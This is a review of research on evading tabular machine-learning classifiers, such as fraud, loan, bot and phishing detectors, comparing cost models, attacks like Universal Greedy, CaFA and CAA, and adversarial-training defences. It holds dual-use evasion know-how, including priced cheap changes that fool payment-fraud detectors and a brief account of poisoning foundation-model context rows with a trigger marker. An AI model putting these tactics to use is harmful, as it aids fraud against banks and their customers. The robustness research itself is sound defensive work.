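g(x) − c(x, x′) ≥ τ

Here g(x) is the gain from a successful attack, such as the payment amount, and τ is the smallest profit the attacker will accept. The condition is the same as c(x, x′) ≤ g(x) − τ, so the attacker has a separate budget for each record. Dalvi and colleagues had also subtracted costs from gains, but in their experiments every spam message was worth the same 20 units.

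Kireev and colleagues give the example of a $267 payment in their conference slides. Switching to another brand of card costs the attacker $20, a new email address $0.50 and a different billing country $14, for a total of $34.50. The attacker would make $232.50 on this payment but would lose $6.50 by making the same changes to a payment of $28.

### One change for $20 or two for $0.30

Kireev and colleagues call their attack Universal Greedy. It gives each possible change the score

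(rise in confidence in the wrong label) / (cost of the change)

and makes the change with the highest score, then repeats this until the label flips or the budget allows nothing more. It needs the classifier's confidence but not its gradients.

In their fraud experiments, changing the device type costs $0.10, because software can fake it. A new email domain costs $0.20, and a different type of payment card costs $20 on a darknet market. Suppose a classifier gives a fraudulent payment a confidence of 0.20 for the label "legitimate", and the attacker needs more than 0.5. With invented confidences, the first round looks like this:

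| Change | Price | New confidence | Rise per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device type | $0.10 | 0.38 | 1.80 |
| Email domain | $0.20 | 0.42 | 1.10 |
| Payment card | $20 | 0.62 | 0.021 |

An attacker with a limit on the number of changes who chooses by confidence picks the card. That one change flips the label and costs $20.

Universal Greedy changes the device first. In the second round, changing the email domain would raise the confidence to 0.55, a gain of 0.85 per dollar, while changing the card would raise it to 0.70, a gain of 0.016 per dollar. The attacker therefore changes the email domain, and the label flips after two changes costing $0.30 in total.

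A limit of one change would allow only the first attack, and a budget of $10 would allow only the second. If the payment is worth $15, the first attack loses $5 and the second earns $14.70. On a $200 payment both are profitable, but an attacker who chooses the first to avoid one extra change earns $19.70 less.

### What a guarantee against one change is worth

If the defender retrains this classifier so that no single change can flip the label, the attacker needs two changes instead of one. But the lowest cost of evasion stays at $0.30, because changing the device and the email domain together still flips the label.

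If the defender knows only that the classifier withstands any k changes, an attack could cost as little as the sum of the k + 1 lowest prices. With these three features, withstanding any one change guarantees a cost of only $0.30, while withstanding any two guarantees $20.30, because the attacker would have to change all three. The value of a count guarantee therefore depends on the prices. In the loan data that Kireev and colleagues use, five features cost $0.10 each to change, so withstanding any four changes guarantees a cost of only $0.50.

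A guarantee stated in money, by contrast, may not cover an attack that makes a single expensive change. If a classifier withstands every attack that costs less than $20, an attacker cannot fool it by changing the device and the email domain, which together cost less than that, but might still fool it by changing only the card, which costs $20 or more.

Allagan and colleagues point out that if some share of detected phishing sites can evade a classifier through one change at the lowest price, the minimal adversarial cost for at least that share is no more than that price. They conclude that a better classifier cannot help unless the features or the prices change. This goes too far, because a classifier that gave no weight to the low-cost features would reduce that share to zero. They also found that, depending on the detector, between 82% and 96% of the edits in the lowest-cost attacks fell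 on three of the 30 features, so making the other 27 harder to change would have had little effect on these attacks.

### When gain per dollar fails

Choosing by gain per dollar can also go wrong. Suppose another fraudulent payment has a confidence of 0.20 and the attacker has a budget of $20. Changing the device raises the confidence to 0.24, changing the email domain raises it to 0.23, and changing both raises it to 0.26. Changing the card alone raises it to 0.62. The device has the highest gain per dollar, 0.40 against 0.021 for the card, so the attacker changes it first. That leaves $19.90, which is not enough for a card. The attacker then changes the email domain and the search ends at 0.26, although changing only the card would have flipped the label within the budget.

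The greedy rule's result can be an arbitrarily small fraction of the best possible one. *Revisiting Modified Greedy Algorithm for Monotone Submodular Maximization with a Knapsack Constraint* (Tang, Tang and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with a budget of 1 and two items. One item is worth 1 and costs 1. The other is worth 2ε and costs ε, where ε is a tiny number. The greedy rule takes the second item because it is worth twice as much per unit of cost. The remaining budget is then too small for the first item, so the total value is 2ε instead of 1.

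The standard remedy is to run the greedy search, separately test the best single choice within the budget, and keep the better result. In the payment example, the separate test finds the card. Wolsey developed this method in 1982, and *The budgeted maximum coverage problem* (Khuller, Moss and Naor, 1999) analysed it for the task of covering as much as possible with sets that have different costs.

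For functions that never decrease and have diminishing returns, Tang and colleagues proved that the method achieves at least 40.5% of the best possible result, up from the 35.7% Wolsey had proved. Many papers cite 39.3% from Khuller and colleagues, whose original proof was flawed, but Tang and colleagues supply a correct one. A more thorough search guarantees 63%, but the number of evaluations can grow with the fifth power of the number of options, which is about 17 million for 28 options.

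Universal Greedy takes its score from this line of work but leaves out the separate test. The omission can hardly matter on the fraud data, because Kireev and colleagues set budgets of $1, $3, $10 and $30. The first three are too small for a card, and the last is enough for all three changes. The omission is more likely to matter on the loan data, where the budgets were $1, $10, $100, $1,000 and $10,000, and the last four match the prices of particular changes. With a $10 budget, an attacker who first spends $0.10 on applying on a different weekday can no longer afford a $10 change of phone details.

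### Three price lists

The researchers used three public data sets:

| Data set | Records | Prices | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| TwitterBot | over 3,400 accounts | $0.025 for likes or retweets, $2 for tweets or replies | number of followers |
| IEEE-CIS | about 600,000 card payments | $0.10 device, $0.20 email domain, $20 card | payment amount |
| Home Credit | about 300,000 loan applications | $0.10 to $1,000 for most changes | loan amount |

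The attacker can change 28 of the 33 features in a loan application. Changing either the weekday or the hour of the application costs $0.10. Changing phone details costs $10, the price of a SIM card. Changing car ownership costs $100, because a friend could hold the car until the bank has decided. Changing the level of education costs $1,000, which could, for example, buy a fake diploma.

The price of a better credit score depends on how far it rises. Kireev and colleagues base it on "piggybacking", in which someone with good credit shares it for a fee. They assume that the helper has a perfect score of 1, that each deal moves the buyer halfway to that score, and that a deal costs $10,000. Raising a score from x to x′ then costs

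$10,000 × log₂((1 − x) / (1 − x′))

Going from 0.5 to 0.75 or from 0.9 to 0.95 takes one deal. Going from 0.5 to about 0.94 takes three deals and costs $30,000. Each of these moves would count as one modification.

Zeng, Bi and colleagues (2026) would not allow this change. Their *FraudBench*, a set of robustness tests for fraud and credit models, assumes that attackers can influence what they report about themselves but cannot freely alter credit-bureau records. If piggybacking works roughly as Kireev and colleagues describe, tests that rule out changes to this feature miss a real attack, though one that would be worthwhile only for a large loan.

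### How well the attack worked

Kireev and colleagues attacked three kinds of classifier: logistic regression, gradient-boosted trees (many small decision trees, each correcting the ones before it) and TabNet, a neural network designed for tables. They compared Universal Greedy with three other ways of scoring a change: the A\* score, potential search and basic greedy. Potential search divides the estimated distance to success by the money left in the budget. Basic greedy divides the confidence after the change, rather than the rise in confidence, by the cost. All four searches keep only one candidate at a time, so this version of A\* does not guarantee the lowest cost.

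These are the attack success rates, averaged over the classifiers. "Break-even" means that the attacker spends no more than the gain.

| Fraud data | $10 | $30 | Break-even | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal Greedy | 45.3% | 56.6% | 56.2% | 68.2% |
| A\* | 42.4% | 55.6% | 55.3% | 53.5% |
| Potential search | 45.3% | 55.1% | 56.2% | – |
| Basic greedy | 42.4% | 55.5% | 55.4% | 53.8% |

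| Bot data | $1,000 | $10,000 | Break-even | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal Greedy | 80.2% | 85.4% | 21.6% | 87.0% |
| A\* | 77.6% | 84.5% | 20.3% | 86.3% |
| Potential search | 80.0% | 85.2% | 21.5% | – |
| Basic greedy | 80.4% | 85.0% | 21.6% | 86.9% |

Universal Greedy was the best or within a fraction of a point of the best in every column. All four scores take prices into account, so the comparison shows which way of using prices works best, but not how much an attacker loses by ignoring prices and choosing by confidence alone.

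In the fraud results, an attacker with a $10 budget could disguise 45.3% of payments. No combination of the three changes costs between $0.30 and $20, so each of these attacks cost 30 cents or less. A budget large enough to buy a card as well raised the success rate only to 56.6%.

The largest lead in the table, 68.2% with no limit, is probably a mistake. Changing all three features costs $20.30 at the listed prices, so a $30 limit excludes no changes and the no-limit column should match the $30 column. When Kireev and colleagues kept 10 or 100 candidates instead of one, the two columns did match, at 56.0% and 56.5%. Apart from the 68.2% figure, keeping more candidates barely changed the results and took longer.

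On the bot data, an attacker with no spending limit could disguise 87% of the accounts, but the disguise was worth its cost for only 22%. This shows why utility matters, although the exact 22% figure means little. It comes from subtracting a cost in dollars from a number of followers, which assumes that each follower is worth $1.

### Gradient attacks and the cheapest attack

The researchers also compared Universal Greedy with PGD, an attack from image research that repeatedly follows the gradient and then moves the record back inside the limit. They adapted PGD to use prices and produce valid categories, and ran it for 100 and 1,000 steps. PGD works only on classifiers with gradients, and they tested it only against TabNet. Universal Greedy succeeded more often and at lower cost under every limit, even though it used only the classifier's confidence. The researchers acknowledge that the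 comparison is not entirely like for like, because no earlier attack used their kind of cost.

Uniform-cost search found the cheapest successful attack on each payment, which gave a minimum to compare with the greedy attack's cost. The median ratio of greedy cost to minimum cost was 1, so at least half of the greedy attacks were as cheap as possible. The mean ratio was 1.03 for TabNet and 1.80 over all three classifiers, and a few greedy attacks cost more than 100 times the minimum.

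At the listed prices, the ratio can exceed 100 only if a new device or email domain would have been enough by itself and the attacker still bought a card. Suppose the email domain alone would raise the confidence from 0.20 to 0.52, the device alone to 0.40, and both together only to 0.45. Universal Greedy changes the device first because it has the higher score, 2.0 per dollar against 1.6. Adding the email domain then fails to flip the label, so the attacker has to buy a card too. The attacker spends $20.30, when the email domain alone would have flipped the label and cost $0.20.

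Such cases must be rare, because the mean would have been higher than 1.80 if more than about 0.8% of the attacks had cost over 100 times the minimum. But they would mislead a defender who used Universal Greedy to estimate the cost of evasion. The defender would think a payment was safe from anyone unwilling to spend $20, when 20 cents was enough.

### Profits on paper

Attackers could disguise nearly every fraudulent payment in the test from TabNet, for an average profit of $125. Average profits on the fraud data ranged from about $10 to $125, depending on the classifier. Attacks on logistic regression had a success rate at least 50 percentage points lower than attacks on TabNet, but logistic regression was right only 62% of the time even without an attack. Profits on loan applications averaged between $400,000 and $600,000.

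These figures depend more on the size of the payments and loans than on the attack. Disguising a payment never costs more than $20.30, and the largest budget for a loan application was $10,000, at most 2.5% of the average profit. The calculation also counts the entire loan as gain, which assumes that the borrower repays nothing and the bank recovers nothing.

The profits also leave out the cost of finding the attack. Kireev and colleagues let the attacker query the classifier freely, and their attacks need thousands of queries. *FRAUD-RLA* (2025), which develops an attack on card-fraud detectors, points out that fraudsters can't test freely, because every query is a real transaction that the bank evaluates. In the first example above, Universal Greedy tests five changed payments before it settles on the $0.30 attack. If the bank blocked the card after one of these tests, a replacement would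 cost $20, about 67 times as much as the attack.

The framework can account for some of this. Kireev and colleagues suggest that an attacker could reduce the gain by the expected loss from being caught. If the attacker had a 30% chance of losing the whole $15 payment, the expected gain would be $10.50, which still leaves a profit of $10.20 after the $0.30 cost of the attack. They did not include this risk in their experiments.

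### Training against the right attacker and the wrong one

The researchers defended their classifiers with adversarial training, in which an attack alters records during training and the classifier learns to label the altered versions correctly. Universal Greedy is too slow for this. It takes 1 to 10 seconds per record, so one pass through 100,000 records would take 28 to 278 hours.

They therefore trained with a faster approximation. It lets a category be partly one value and partly another, such as 70% Visa and 30% MasterCard, so that the attacker can follow the gradient. The approximate cost is never higher than the real one, so the attacker in training can afford every change a real attacker could, plus some mixtures that could never occur.

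Cost-based training gives the attacker the same budget for every record. Utility-based training gives each record a budget of g(x) − τ, or zero if that is negative, so it concentrates on the records worth most to an attacker.

A defence also has to beat the simplest alternative, which is to remove every feature the attacker can change. That makes the modelled attacks impossible but may lower accuracy:

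| Data set | All features | Changeable features removed | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| TwitterBot | 77.5% | 77.3% | 56.6% |
| IEEE-CIS | 75.5% | 68.5% | 50.0% |
| Home Credit | 68.0% | 55.6% | 50.1% |

Removing the features from the bot detector lowers its accuracy by only 0.2 points and stops an attack that succeeded on up to 87% of accounts. Kireev and colleagues saw no room to improve on this defence and tested adversarial training only on payments and loans.

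Both kinds of training worked when the defender's assumptions about the attacker were right. After cost-based training, attackers made substantial profits only by spending more than the defender had planned for. A defender who planned for $10 and faced an attacker with $1,000 was still badly exposed. After utility-based training on payments, attackers succeeded only if they would accept a smaller profit than the defender had assumed. On loans, some attackers still made large profits, but even training against only attackers who wanted at least $1 million cut the success rate by 40%, with no loss of accuracy.

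The two defences differed more when the defender had assumed the wrong attacker. Utility-based training also helped against attackers with a fixed budget on both data sets. Cost-based training was less reliable against attackers who sought profit. It helped on the payments data, but assuming a $30 budget reduced accuracy so much that removing the changeable features would have been better. On the loan data it hardly helped, and in some cases attackers earned more than they did from the undefended classifier.

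This is probably because a fixed budget suits few records. Planning for an attacker who will spend up to $30 protects a $15 payment against the purchase of a card that no profit-seeking attacker would buy, and gives a $2,000 payment the same protection. Kireev and colleagues recommend utility-based training when the defender does not know what the attacker wants. But when they also let the attacker raise the payment amount, at a cost of $1 per dollar, utility-based training still helped, but planning for a stronger attacker no longer reliably produced a stronger defence.

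### If the prices are wrong

All of these results depend on estimated prices, which can vary widely. In the loan data, each $1 of overstated income costs $1, so overstating income by $20,000 costs $20,000. *Transferable Adversarial Robustness for Categorical Data via Universal Robust Embeddings* (Kireev, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2023) prices a false income in another set of credit applications at about $10, the cost of a fake payslip. Estimates of the attacker's gain, such as $1 per follower, are no more certain.

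Kireev and colleagues reply that a defender needs only a lower bound on the attacker's costs, not exact prices. If no estimate exceeds the true price, any attack that a real attacker can afford also fits the budget at the estimated prices. A classifier that withstands every attack within the budget at the estimated prices therefore withstands every attack that the real attacker can afford.

The reply holds only if the estimates are lower bounds, and some of the published ones may not be. If a $10 payslip is enough, an estimate of $20,000 is far too high. The fraud experiments price any new email domain at $0.20, but the follow-up paper found Yahoo addresses on sale for $0.12. It must also be valid to add the prices together. If a darknet seller offered a card, an email account and a matching device profile together for $12, the total of $20.30 would be too high even if each separate price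 were correct.

A lower bound on cost is not enough for utility-based training either. The budget for each record is the gain minus the smallest acceptable profit, so a defender who underestimates the gain or overestimates the profit attackers require will plan for too small a budget. Even with the right budget, adversarial training does not guarantee robustness. Kireev and colleagues tested their classifiers with a greedy attack, which can miss attacks that would succeed.

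If the defender's estimates of the attacker's costs are too low, the classifier learns to ignore useful evidence. If every change is assumed to be free, the defender might as well remove the changeable features, which lowers accuracy on payments from 75.5% to 68.5%. The follow-up paper keeps more of the evidence by giving each email domain its own price, from $0.12 for a Hotmail address to $50 for an Earthlink one, which requires an internet subscription. Some domains no longer accept new users, so their price is infinite. A payment from such an address is more likely to be genuine, and a classifier can safely use this evidence. The earlier training method lost this evidence because it applied the price of the cheapest switch to all domains.

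Using the detailed prices, Kireev and colleagues trained models that were more accurate than the earlier method's, both with and without an attack. They had also improved the approximation used in training, so the gain did not come from the prices alone. In another test, they transferred what a neural network had learned about the categories to a boosted-tree model. On payments data, this raised the tree model's accuracy against an attacker with a $10 budget from 53.9% to 78.5%, while its accuracy without an attack fell only from 81.2% to 79.3%.

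Some conclusions need only rough prices. In the $0.30 example, changing the device and the email domain together would be no more expensive than changing the card even if the email domain cost $19.90, almost 100 times as much. Allagan and colleagues similarly argue that their findings depend on which changes are cheaper, not on the exact costs. Doubling every price would not affect which change has the highest gain per dollar, but it would affect which attacks fit a fixed budget and which payments are worth attacking. A claim such as "evasion costs at least $20" therefore needs accurate absolute prices.

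Setting a limit without using prices still involves guesswork. Limiting the number of changes implies that a new card costs as much as a new email domain, and limiting distance requires someone to decide how far is too far. Zeng and colleagues let each processed feature move by at most 0.1. Switching from one card type to another moves two columns by 1 each, so an attacker who kept strictly to this limit could never change the card type, no matter how much they spent.

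Kireev and colleagues are more cautious in their conclusion than in their reply about lower bounds. They say the main limitation of their work is that the defences rely on "strong assumptions", since the defender has to estimate the attacker's goal, costs, budget and gains. They tested defences built for the wrong attacker by varying the goal and the budget, but attacker and defender always used the same price list. They call for more research on what happens when the defender's model of the attacker is wrong, a question the follow-up paper also leaves open.

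## Attacks on tables without known prices

A price list for payments is of no use for hospital records, and for most tables nobody has drawn one up. Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues (2025), in *CaFA*, present an attack that replaces prices with two measures that a program can calculate from the data. One is the number of changed features. The other is the largest change to any one feature, after dividing each change by the feature's range:

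max |δᵢ| / Rᵢ, over all ordered features

Here δᵢ is the change in feature i, and Rᵢ is the feature's highest possible value minus its lowest. Ben-Tov and colleagues interpret the rescaled change as how much work is done on a feature, and the count as how varied the work is. They limit the largest rescaled change to 1/30, so a feature that runs from 0 to 60 can move by at most 2, and then try to change as few features as possible. The size of a change doesn't matter within the limit, so the attack again minimises a count.

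### Mining, perturbing and repairing

CaFA first collects rules that a valid record must satisfy. Some follow from how engineers built the table, such as the rule that a yes-or-no feature can't be 0.5. Others connect several features. CaFA mines these from the training data as denial constraints, each of which lists conditions that can't all hold for a pair of records. One record in the pair is a fixed reference. If the reference is a web page with 100% empty links and no links to other sites, a rule could forbid any page with 100% empty links from linking to other sites.

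The mining program allows a few exceptions to each rule, so that one malformed record does not eliminate a useful one. Ben-Tov and colleagues kept about 5,000 rules per data set. In the bank data, 12% of genuine test records broke at least one rule, and 25% of the records that the researchers had made impossible broke none.

The second stage, TabPGD, adapts the gradient attack PGD to tables. At each step, it moves every ordered feature in the direction that increases the classifier's error, by an amount proportional to the feature's range. It rounds features that must be whole numbers and allows only valid categories. After each run, CaFA takes the feature that contributed least, freezes it at its original value and runs TabPGD again, for up to 30 rounds. This is a greedy search in reverse, because it starts with many changes, removes them one at a time and never restores them.

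The altered record may still break a mined rule. In the third stage, a logic solver (a program that finds values satisfying a set of conditions) changes as few features as possible to make the record satisfy every rule. The solver does not use the classifier, so a repair can undo the attack. On phishing pages, repairs raised the share of records that satisfied the rules from 50% to 93%, but lowered the share that fooled the classifier from 94% to 64%. The share that did both rose from 47% to 59%, while the average number of changed features rose from 2.1 to 3.1.

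### How often CaFA succeeded

The researchers attacked neural networks on three data sets. The success rates count only records that fooled the classifier and obeyed the mined rules:

| Data set | Features | CaFA | Best earlier attack | Features CaFA changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing pages | 10 | 58.5% | 43.5% | 3.1 (31%) |
| Bank customers | 11 | 27.3% | 14.1% | 4.1 (37%) |
| Personal incomes | 13 | 32.4% | 25.4% | 3.2 (25%) |

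Ben-Tov and colleagues state that CaFA changes 15–30% of the features on average, but in their detailed results the range is 18–26% before the repairs and 25–37% after. The paper defines success rates as shares of all test records, without excluding those the classifier gets wrong even without an attack. The classifier gets 11% of the bank customer records wrong, so the lowest success rates there may partly reflect ordinary errors.

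Dropping changes had little effect on CaFA's success rate for two of the data sets. With this step, CaFA changed 4.1 features per bank record instead of 6.7, and its success rate fell by only one percentage point. On phishing pages, however, the success rate fell from 67.0% to 58.5%.

As with the filters on text, the success rate depends heavily on how strict the rules are. In one test on bank records, CaFA succeeded on roughly 78% of records with about 100 mined rules and about 30% with 5,000. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) applies CaFA to another family of classifiers, and its results will depend on the mined rules in the same way.

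Ben-Tov and colleagues also tried to build the altered records by hand, starting from 11 real phishing pages. Up to six of the 11 (55%) became working pages that evaded the classifier. For one page, the altered record required one more character in the web address, one fewer digit, and a function that opens an email. The researchers put the function in a part of the code that never runs, and the page looked the same. In this test, a version of CaFA that only kept the number of changes low did as well as the version that also used the mined rules, because the rules did not capture some subtle relations between types of link.

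### Two ties

The following changes to a phishing page show what the rescaled measure adds to a count. The ranges in the data, invented for this example, are 240 characters for the length of the web address, 60 for the number of digits in it and 3,600 days for the age of the domain.

| Version | Changes | Features changed | Largest rescaled change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | length 80 → 86, digits 12 → 11 | 2 | 0.025 |
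| B | length 80 → 200, digits 12 → 11 | 2 | 0.500 |
| C | digits 12 → 10 | 1 | 0.033 |
| D | domain age 30 → 150 days | 1 | 0.033 |

A and B have the same count but differ on the rescaled measure, and CaFA's limit allows only A. This can reflect a real difference in effort. Ben-Tov and colleagues found that small edits to an address were easy, while a drastic one might require buying a new domain. But a large edit isn't necessarily harder, since an attacker may be able to add 120 characters to the end of an address in seconds.

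C and D tie on both measures. Removing two digits takes a minute, while ageing a domain by 120 days takes 120 days, unless the attacker buys an older one. Allagan and colleagues cite measurements in which half of phishing campaigns lasted less than 21 hours, so few attackers could wait 120 days. Dividing by the range puts days and digits on the same scale, but it does not account for how long each change takes.

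The scale also depends on extreme records. If one page in the data had 600 digits in its address, the limit of 1/30 would let the attacker change 20 digits instead of two. The rescaled measure covers only ordered features, so switching to a new payment card and faking a device type would each count as one changed feature, although the first was 200 times as expensive in the fraud experiments.

### Weights for what a reviewer would check

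Ballet, Renard and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data*, weight each change by the importance of the feature. They imagine a loan applicant whose false entries have to get past a bank employee as well as a classifier. The employee will check the salary closely and ignore the number of pets. Their attack, LowProFool, therefore tries to keep this quantity small:

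√ Σ (vᵢ δᵢ)²

where vᵢ is the importance of feature i. If salary has a weight of 0.8 and pets a weight of 0.1, moving the salary by 0.1 counts as 0.08, while moving the number of pets by 0.4 counts as only 0.04.

On four credit data sets, LowProFool fooled the classifier on 86–97% of records. DeepFool, an image attack that searches for a small change that reaches the classifier's boundary, fooled it on nearly all of them. LowProFool moved the records 1.7 times as far as DeepFool did on average, but its weighted distance, which it is designed to keep small, was lower on every data set.

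These weights describe an attacker who fears being noticed, and they may not reflect the effort a change takes. Income would get a high weight even if a fake payslip is cheap, while an applicant's age might get a low one although nobody can change it. Ballet and colleagues also used each feature's correlation with the correct label instead of asking bank employees what they check. In *Investigating Imperceptibility of Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data* (2024), LowProFool's changes were the most perceptible of the three attacks without a fixed distance limit, partly because it made larger changes to features with a narrow spread. That study also used calculated measures of imperceptibility.

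### Separate limits for raising and lowering

An expert who can't name a price may still know that one change is harder than another. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications*, have an expert sort the changes to each feature into four classes: negligible, low, medium and high cost. Raising and lowering a feature can fall into different classes. For example, adding unused libraries to a malicious program is easier than removing ones it needs. Each class has its own limit, so the attacker can move feature xⱼ anywhere in the interval

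[xⱼ − lⱼ, xⱼ + hⱼ]

with a small lⱼ or hⱼ where the change is expensive. This would break the tie between C and D. If negligible-cost features could move by 20% and high-cost ones by 1%, the attacker could remove the two digits but not age the domain.

Chen and colleagues use the limits to train decision trees, which sort records by whether a feature is above or below a threshold. In one of their illustrations, the usual threshold separates six records perfectly, but an attacker can push two of them across it, leaving four correct. A different threshold gets one record wrong from the start, but an attacker within the limits can't push any record across it, so five stay correct. On a detector of spam links on Twitter, the best model trained this way was 10.6 times as hard to evade as an ordinarily trained one, as measured by a weighted sum. The weights rest on the same kind of expert judgement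 as the limits, so the figure's reliability depends on that judgement.

The method assumes a limit on how much the attacker can change each feature but no limit on the total, so the attacker can push every feature to its limit at once. The classes also mix a change's monetary cost with whether it breaks the attack and whether it looks suspicious, because the expert considers all three when ranking it. The size of each limit is a setting to tune, and Chen and colleagues found that planning for larger changes usually lowered accuracy without always making the model more robust.

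### Rules between features

Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, put most of their effort into making sure that the altered record could exist. People write the rules by hand, and there are four kinds. They state which features the attacker can't change, the range of each feature, its type, and how features relate to one another. In the credit data, for instance, a loan must run for 36 or 60 months, and an applicant can't have more open accounts than accounts in total. The attack turns this into a penalty:

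min(|term − 36|, |term − 60|) + max(0, open accounts − total accounts)

A record of a 40-month loan to someone with 12 open accounts but only 10 accounts in total has a penalty of 4 + 2 = 6, and a valid record has a penalty of 0. The attack, called CAA, first runs a fast gradient search to fool the classifier while reducing the penalty. It then runs a slower evolutionary search only on records where the gradient search fails.

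CAA did at least as well as every other attack tested in 19 of 20 combinations of data set and model. One of those attacks, the graph search that Kulynych and Kireev used in the bot and fraud studies, took up to 418 times as long as CAA.

Besides the rules, CAA's only constraint is a limit of 0.5 on the straight-line distance between the original and altered records after rescaling. It therefore assumes that an attacker can't break a rule but finds all permitted changes of the same length equally easy. Simonetto and colleagues chose this distance because it is the most established. They note that nobody had compared the alternatives, including the importance weights and the dollar prices, with one another or with human judgement.

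The result of a test also depends on whether the rules are applied during the attack or afterwards. Zeng and colleagues attacked loan records without any rules, then discarded the impossible results and had an average of 3.7 successful examples left. When they enforced the rules during the attack and blocked changes to features that borrowers can't control, the average was 2,832.3 with the same distance limit. A classifier can therefore look safe only because the test attack produced impossible records that were later discarded.

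### Tabular foundation models

A tabular foundation model learns from large numbers of artificial tables. It can then classify new records without further training, using labelled examples, called the context, supplied alongside them. Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*, attacked two such models with CAA. The table gives each model's accuracy on the class that the attacker wants to disguise, before and after the attack. XGBoost is a widely used boosted-tree model, and STG was the most robust of the conventional models.

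| Model | Credit | Phishing addresses | Hospital patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFNv2 | 59.7% → 9.0% | 97.1% → 25.2% | 70.7% → 30.8% |
| TabICL | 59.6% → 10.2% | 96.7% → 20.2% | 75.5% → 30.5% |
| XGBoost | 67.9% → 10.3% | 97.4% → 16.3% | 80.4% → 35.7% |
| STG | 66.0% → 52.6% | 93.3% → 56.9% | 77.6% → 63.6% |

The foundation models were about as fragile as XGBoost and much more fragile than STG. On the credit data, replacing context examples with altered ones that kept their correct labels raised accuracy under attack from 9.9% to as much as 41.2%. Djilani and colleagues could not use CaFA because its mining program can't handle too many constraints. Their tables have 28 to 186 features, compared with 10 to 13 in the CaFA experiments.

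Doubling the distance limit from 0.5 to 1.0 made little difference in these tests, except on the hospital data. Raising the number of evolutionary search rounds from 50 to 200 more than halved the models' accuracy on phishing addresses. Simonetto and colleagues had seen the same pattern on botnet traffic, where a larger distance limit had little effect but ten times as many search rounds reduced two models' accuracy to zero. The attacker was limited mainly by computation, which neither a distance nor a count of changed features includes.

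In *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, Nassiri, Challa and colleagues (2026) compared attacks on TabPFN-2.5, TabICL and XGBoost with a useful control, random changes within the same limit. They used two sets of network traffic records and the same rescaled limit for every feature. With a limit of half a standard deviation, random changes fooled TabICL almost as often as the attack did on one data set, a difference of 0.6 percentage points. On the other, the attack's success rate was 51 points higher. The attacker could change all 75 or 114 features at once, and Nassiri and colleagues say that their results do not show that anyone could generate such traffic.

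An attacker who can tamper with the context could alter its rows instead. Ten doctored rows out of 2,000 were enough to make both foundation models accept at least 95% of malicious records that carried a chosen marker. For this attack, it would be more natural to count the rows changed than the features changed.

### Estimating effort from time

The phishing study by Allagan and colleagues comes closer than any other 2026 work to measuring the attacker's effort. However, they set the costs themselves, using published data on how long campaigns last, and did not observe what attackers spend. Ben-Tov and colleagues built altered pages by hand but reported only whether each page was possible, not how long it took to build.

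The time an attack takes can be recorded directly. In *A Critical Appraisal and Motivated Intruder Test of A Search Dataset Anonymised* (2026), which studied a different kind of attack, testers who tried to re-identify people in anonymised search data logged 283 hours of work for 93 hits, or about three hours per hit. They spent 98 of those hours on strategy and planning. A similar log for evasion attacks would include the time spent finding a change as well as making it.

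### Keeping a count when prices are unknown

Ben-Tov and colleagues object that attacks with monetary prices can't be applied generically, because somebody must set the prices for each domain. Counting changed features requires no prices, and two laboratories that use the same features will get the same count. Changing fewer features also tends to keep a record valid. On phishing pages, the step in which CaFA reduces the number of changed features raised the share of records that obeyed the mined rules from 19% to 50% before any repair.

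The number of changes can also be a reasonable guide to cost if the costs of individual changes do not differ much. Suppose that every change costs between c_min and c_max, and that a successful attack needs at least k changes. An attack with k changes costs at most k · c_max, and any successful attack costs at least k · c_min. The attack with the fewest changes therefore costs at most c_max / c_min times the minimum. This factor is 8 for Allagan and colleagues' costs, which run from 1 to 8. For the payment fraud costs it is 200, which is too large to be of much use.

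However, counting changes also sets prices, because it treats every change as equally expensive. Chen and colleagues make this objection to standard distances, which assume that all features are equally expensive to change and that raising a feature costs as much as lowering it. *Adversarial Robustness in Financial Machine Learning* (2025), for example, allows a change of 0.05 to any feature the attacker can influence and calls this the largest realistic manipulation. Its examples of such features include repayment amounts, device data and self-reported income, which have little in common.

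Equal prices are not neutral either, because the total cost then depends on how engineers divided the record into features. The page in the earlier example needed one more character and one fewer digit in its address. Replacing one digit with two letters makes both changes, so a single edit counts as two changed features. If the table had recorded only the address's length, the same edit would have counted as one.
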